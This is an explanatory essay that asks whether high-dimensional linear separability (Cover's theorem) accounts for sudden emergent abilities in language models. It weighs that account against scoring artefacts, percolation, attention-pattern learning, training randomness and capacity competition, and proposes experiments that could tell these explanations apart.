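On a test of three-digit addition, a language model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites these figures as an example of a sudden capability gain. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in 2022 and called them *emergent abilities*, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have.

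Larger models usually have wider layers, so their activations have more dimensions. With random labels, a small increase in dimension can take a set of points from almost certainly inseparable to almost certainly separable. If an ability depended on separating such a set, it would appear suddenly as models grew.

### Three versions of the argument

*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, by Ilya Levin, starts from Cover's theorem but does not discuss sudden capability gains. Levin infers that a perceptron's role changes as the dimension grows. In a few dimensions, it is a logical device because its hyperplane expresses a definite rule, such as AND, and cannot express many others. In thousands of dimensions, the perceptron can produce almost any labeling and only indicates a direction. Levin calls this change a phase transition and uses it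 to explain how a network with fixed weights can respond so differently to different prompts.

Part of Levin's account goes beyond Cover's theorem. Levin writes that the fraction of labelings a hyperplane can realise approaches 1 for any number of points up to 2d, but at exactly 2d points the fraction is one half in every dimension. Levin also writes that a single parameter, the dimension, governs the transition, whereas in Cover's theorem the number of points per dimension matters too. At three points per dimension, a hyperplane can realise one labeling in seven when d = 3 and fewer than one in a hundred million when d = 100. Extra dimensions therefore don't guarantee separability if the number of points grows with them, and developers usually train larger models on more data.

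Levin acknowledges that real data are not in general position and argues that a network's layers fold and flatten the data until a hyperplane can separate the classes. On this view, much depends on what the layers learn, and the number of dimensions is only part of the explanation.

Wayne Joubert's post *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, on John D. Cook's blog, is about sudden gains but does not mention separability. Joubert offers a plausibility argument that starts with problems that can be solved only with enough parameters or components. A polynomial needs N coefficients to pass through N arbitrary points, a clustering method needs N centres to represent N clusters well, and a circuit that adds 1 to any 8-bit number needs some minimum number of logic gates. Joubert argues that a language model's parameters similarly hold a limited number of bits, which training spreads over many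 tasks. As models grow, the bits available for one task eventually become sufficient for an accurate algorithm, and the ability appears.

In all three examples, however, an approximate solution is available before the exact one. If the N values are random, the best polynomial with k coefficients leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − k/N of the original squared error, so 99 coefficients for 100 points remove 99% of it. With one centre too few, only two clusters have to share a centre. A circuit that never changes the top bit uses fewer gates and still gives the right answer for 254 of the 256 bytes. Joubert concedes that smaller circuits can solve part of the problem, and that language models seem to do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, which would make improvement more gradual.

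*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) connects capacity thresholds to sudden gains most directly. Bai treats Cover's result as a special case of Gardner's capacity and models emergent abilities as a phase transition. In this account, as a model's width, depth or parameter count grows, the amount of knowledge it encodes crosses a critical threshold, and its ability to draw inferences jumps. Bai does not derive this threshold for language models, and the only support offered is preliminary results from the same research group.

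### What the explanation requires

For Cover's threshold to explain a jump between two models, four conditions must hold:

- The task amounts to labeling a fixed set of inputs.
- The labels are as good as random relative to the model's features.
- The effective dimension is below the boundary in the smaller model and above it in the larger one.
- The score rewards only complete success.

#### A fixed set of inputs

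Most tests of ability use questions that the model has not seen. If the labels are random, a model that has just become able to separate its training points would still have to guess on new ones. If the labels follow a rule, its test error is near the double descent peak. Krakauer and colleagues argue that double descent is not evidence of emergence, since ordinary linear regression also shows it.

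Longer answers are even harder to treat as a fixed set of inputs, because each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The language model that evaluated logical expressions did far better when it wrote out its steps, even though the number of dimensions stayed the same.

#### Random labels

Addition does not meet the second condition. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a yes-or-no question about their sum, such as whether its tens digit is at least 5, gives each pair a label. If these labels were effectively random relative to the features, a hyperplane would need about 405,000 dimensions to classify every pair correctly. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model, has layers of 12,288 units. Cover's count of the labelings a hyperplane can produce in that many dimensions implies that even the best one would almost certainly match random labels for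 no more than about 70% of the pairs. GPT-3 got 80% of the full sums right, so its features must reflect the rules of addition.

Arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, are closer to random labels, but networks store them across all their parameters. The experiments on memorisation suggest that the number of bits a model can store grows roughly in proportion to its size. The share of a long list of facts that a model stores should therefore rise steadily as models grow, which also counts against Bai's version.

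#### A dimension that crosses the boundary

The effective dimension depends on what the layers have learned, so it can't be inferred from a model's width. Levin and Joubert do not report measuring it. During training, d_crit fell gradually in networks whose accuracy rose suddenly, so better separability need not produce a jump in accuracy at the same time.

The number of parameters may also be the wrong variable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises 2024 research which found that a model's abilities correlate more closely with its pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) than with its parameter count, and often appear at a particular loss. If a narrow model and a wide model gain an ability at the same loss, even though the narrow one trained for longer, a critical width cannot explain the gain.

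The theory is unfinished for the kind of network that language models use. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) gives separability thresholds for a single attention layer and for two linear classifiers, but these are conjectures because the derivation is heuristic.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a task consists of 4,000 random labels and counts as solved only if a hyperplane gets every label right. The chance of success rises from 5% at about 1,948 dimensions to 95% at about 2,052, a 5% increase in width. If each model in a series is twice as wide as the one before, the chance that any of them falls in this range is about 1 in 13. Otherwise, the chance of success jumps from below 5% to above 95% between two neighbouring models.

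The jump from chance disappears without the all-or-nothing score. The share of individual labels that the best hyperplane gets right changes much less, because fitting about 2d of the 4,000 labels and guessing the rest already gives an accuracy of about ½ + d/4,000, or 75% at half the critical width.

Suppose a benchmark contains many such tasks, with label counts spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 16,000. Their thresholds then range from 500 to 8,000 dimensions, and each doubling of the width within that range makes another quarter of the tasks solvable.

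| Width d | Chance of fitting all 4,000 labels | Share of the 4,000 labels the best hyperplane gets right | Share of benchmark tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | almost 0 | at least 62% | 0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | at least 75% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 50% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark score would jump only if many tasks had nearly the same number of labels per effective dimension, and there is no obvious reason why they should. A smooth benchmark curve therefore doesn't rule out sharp thresholds for individual tasks.

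Sudden gains in individual skills can also add up to a smooth curve when separability plays no part. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple model in which the strength of each skill is the product of two weights in successive layers. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so a skill that starts near zero grows slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off. A skill that starts at a ten-thousandth of its final strength takes 1.6 times as long to reach 10% as to go from 10% to 90%. Skills that come up often in the training data develop first, and if their frequencies follow a power law, the individual rises combine into a smooth improvement. After calibration on one skill, the model closely matched how a small nonlinear network learned the others as training time, data or parameters increased.

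### Scores without partial credit

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied to Wei and colleagues in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the jumps came from the choice of score. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the share of fully correct sums rose sharply with model size, but accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last increase is still large, but the 175-billion-parameter model is more than 13 times the size of the one before it.

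Wei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that all-or-nothing scores could make steady improvement look sudden. CSET points out that researchers devised the smoother scores only after they had seen the jumps, so it remained unclear whether the smoother scores could predict new abilities. An all-or-nothing score may also be more useful, since a program that almost works may be no better than one that doesn't work at all.

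Barak (2023) argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that the jumps are not just artefacts, because many real tasks take a long chain of steps and one mistake can ruin the result. With 20 independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 80% to 99% raises the success rate of the whole from about 1% to 82%. Researchers may not know what the steps are until a model can do the task, so smooth improvement in the steps may not help them predict the jump. There was a recent jump on a test of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, with safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

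*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and notes that loss and the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly where accuracy jumps. But the choice of score does not explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' own count of data sets in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Of the data sets with the most abrupt improvements, 8% still showed them under smoother scores.

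A separability threshold produces a jump from near zero only if scoring is all-or-nothing, and all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump without such a threshold.

### Connections between pieces of data

Some sudden gains also appear in smooth measures. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided into ten classes. A sentence could combine only words from compatible classes. The network learned to write valid sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words.

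The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect, and the training loss dropped. Scores on unscrambling and building sentences rose shortly afterwards, including scores that gave partial credit. The network's size was fixed throughout, so added dimensions cannot explain these gains.

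Later, the network began to accept combinations of entities and properties that did not appear together in its training data. Lubana and colleagues compare this to *percolation*, the formation of one large connected cluster as links are added at random. Each combination in the training data links an entity to a property. If the data link both "man" and "lawyer" to some of the same properties, the network can infer that a lawyer can walk from training examples in which a man can. In a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, a large cluster forms once the data contain about √(90 × 1,800), or roughly 400, of the 162,000 possible links.

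This threshold becomes sharper as the numbers of entities and properties grow, as Cover's does with dimension, but the critical quantity here is the number of different combinations in the data. The model predicts that four times as many properties should double the training time before the transition, and two measures of valid combinations followed this rule. For unscrambling, the delay grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, and Lubana and colleagues do not explain why. The transition is also gentler than the earlier jump, since accuracy starts to climb faster instead of jumping to a new level. These experiments varied the amount of data, so they do not directly explain jumps between models of different sizes.

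### Abilities built from other abilities

A model may not gain an ability that combines several simpler ones until it has learned the last of them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple tasks, including changing word forms, logical reasoning and arithmetic, in four families of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Models reached a given accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. They mostly learned tasks that combined others after learning the component tasks.

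The models' internal representations of known tasks also predicted how accuracy on new combined tasks would develop during training, with R² between 0.68 and 0.84. This fits the idea that models build new abilities from older ones. A fixed order alone would be weaker evidence, because the tasks in the second worked example also follow a fixed order, from the fewest labels to the most. The order also doesn't show that combined abilities appear more abruptly than simple ones.

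### Chance in training

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump in ability is due to luck. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes, the scores formed a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes.

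As the models grew, the probability of success rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Results from only one model per size could therefore show a jump or a steady rise, depending on the random seeds. The clusters of successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the largest loss on any digit instead of counting exact answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

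They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 seeds, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they had not relearned how to give a valid answer, while others scored at or above chance. All copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around chance or better.

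The addition experiments also provide some of the best evidence for a capacity threshold. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer when depth was fixed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. But most runs succeeded only with larger models, so in a typical series of models the jump would come well after this minimum. A threshold in the number of dimensions also doesn't explain why single-layer models failed however wide they were.

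Chance also affects success near Cover's threshold, but only over a narrow range of widths. In the first worked example, the probability of success rises from 5% to 95% as width increases by 5%. If success still depends on chance over several doublings of width, this threshold can't be the main cause.

#### Finding the right attention pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, offer a more specific account of this luck. They examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia language model, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the time varied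 from run to run.

The ability appeared when certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, learned useful patterns. For example, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the model saved just before the ability appeared and imposed the later model's attention patterns on up to 16 heads. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model was just as wide and could already use the patterns, but it had not yet learned them.

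Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 outputs, each the parity of three out of 16 bits. Its loss fell in sudden steps as it learned which bits mattered for each output. When they biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Adding attention heads made learning more efficient, but adding dimensions to each head brought diminishing returns beyond a minimum. For tasks like these, larger models seem to do better mainly because they learn the right attention patterns sooner. Attention determines what information reaches later layers, so separability may still improve when a pattern appears, but the improvement would come from learning rather than from added dimensions.

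### Competition for capacity

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) comes close to testing Joubert's idea of a shared bit budget. It studies models trained on a mixture of web text and a smaller data set dense with facts. To minimise its loss, a model with limited capacity should use that capacity where it improves predictions most. A small model gains most from learning the patterns of ordinary web text. As model size increases, the further gains from web text shrink, until at some size storing facts improves predictions more. The best allocation can change discontinuously at that size.

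Recall of the facts did change abruptly with model size and with their proportion in the training mixture. The theory also predicts that the critical proportion follows a power law in model size. One suggested remedy is to remove some of the facts at random. If the remaining facts fill the same proportion of the mixture, each one appears more often and is more useful to store, so the model can store more facts in total even though it trains on a smaller set.

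Limited capacity can therefore cause a real jump, much as Joubert suggests. But the critical size then depends on how often the facts occur and what else the model has to learn. If the jump came from a separability threshold, the critical size should instead depend on the number of labels and the geometry of the features. Changing the mixture without changing the facts would help distinguish these explanations, as long as the experimenter also checks whether the features have changed.

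### Observations that would favour separability

A simple test is to train a new linear readout on the activations of the smaller model that fails, then try it on new questions. If the readout succeeds, the answers were already separable and the model failed for another reason. This happened with the search models, whose document vectors allowed good results that their query vectors failed to produce. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on a task can make the ability appear in smaller models, which suggests that some of them have enough capacity. But fine-tuning is a less direct test because it can change the features as well as the readout.

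If no readout works on the smaller model but one works on the larger, separability has improved. To test whether the number of dimensions is responsible, the experimenter could project the larger model's activations onto as many random dimensions as the smaller model has. If the separability account is right, the readout will then fail, and it will recover at a dimension calculated in advance from the number of labels. If the readout still works after the projection, the larger model must have better features.

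Changing the number of labels would be a stronger test. With random labels and features in general position, going from 4,000 to 8,000 labels should double the critical dimension from 2,000 to 4,000. The range over which success goes from 5% to 95% should also narrow, from about 5% of the critical dimension with 4,000 labels to about 0.5% with 400,000. Measuring this would take many runs at closely spaced widths, with the same training method and the same amount of training per label. If luck in training explained the sudden gains, there would be no reason to expect the doubling or this rate of narrowing.

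Accuracy on individual items would be another check. If random labels become separable at a certain width, a well-trained readout should already classify at least about three quarters of them correctly at half that width. Accuracy that stays at chance on every item until just before the jump would not fit this pattern, even if the larger model's answers were perfectly separable.
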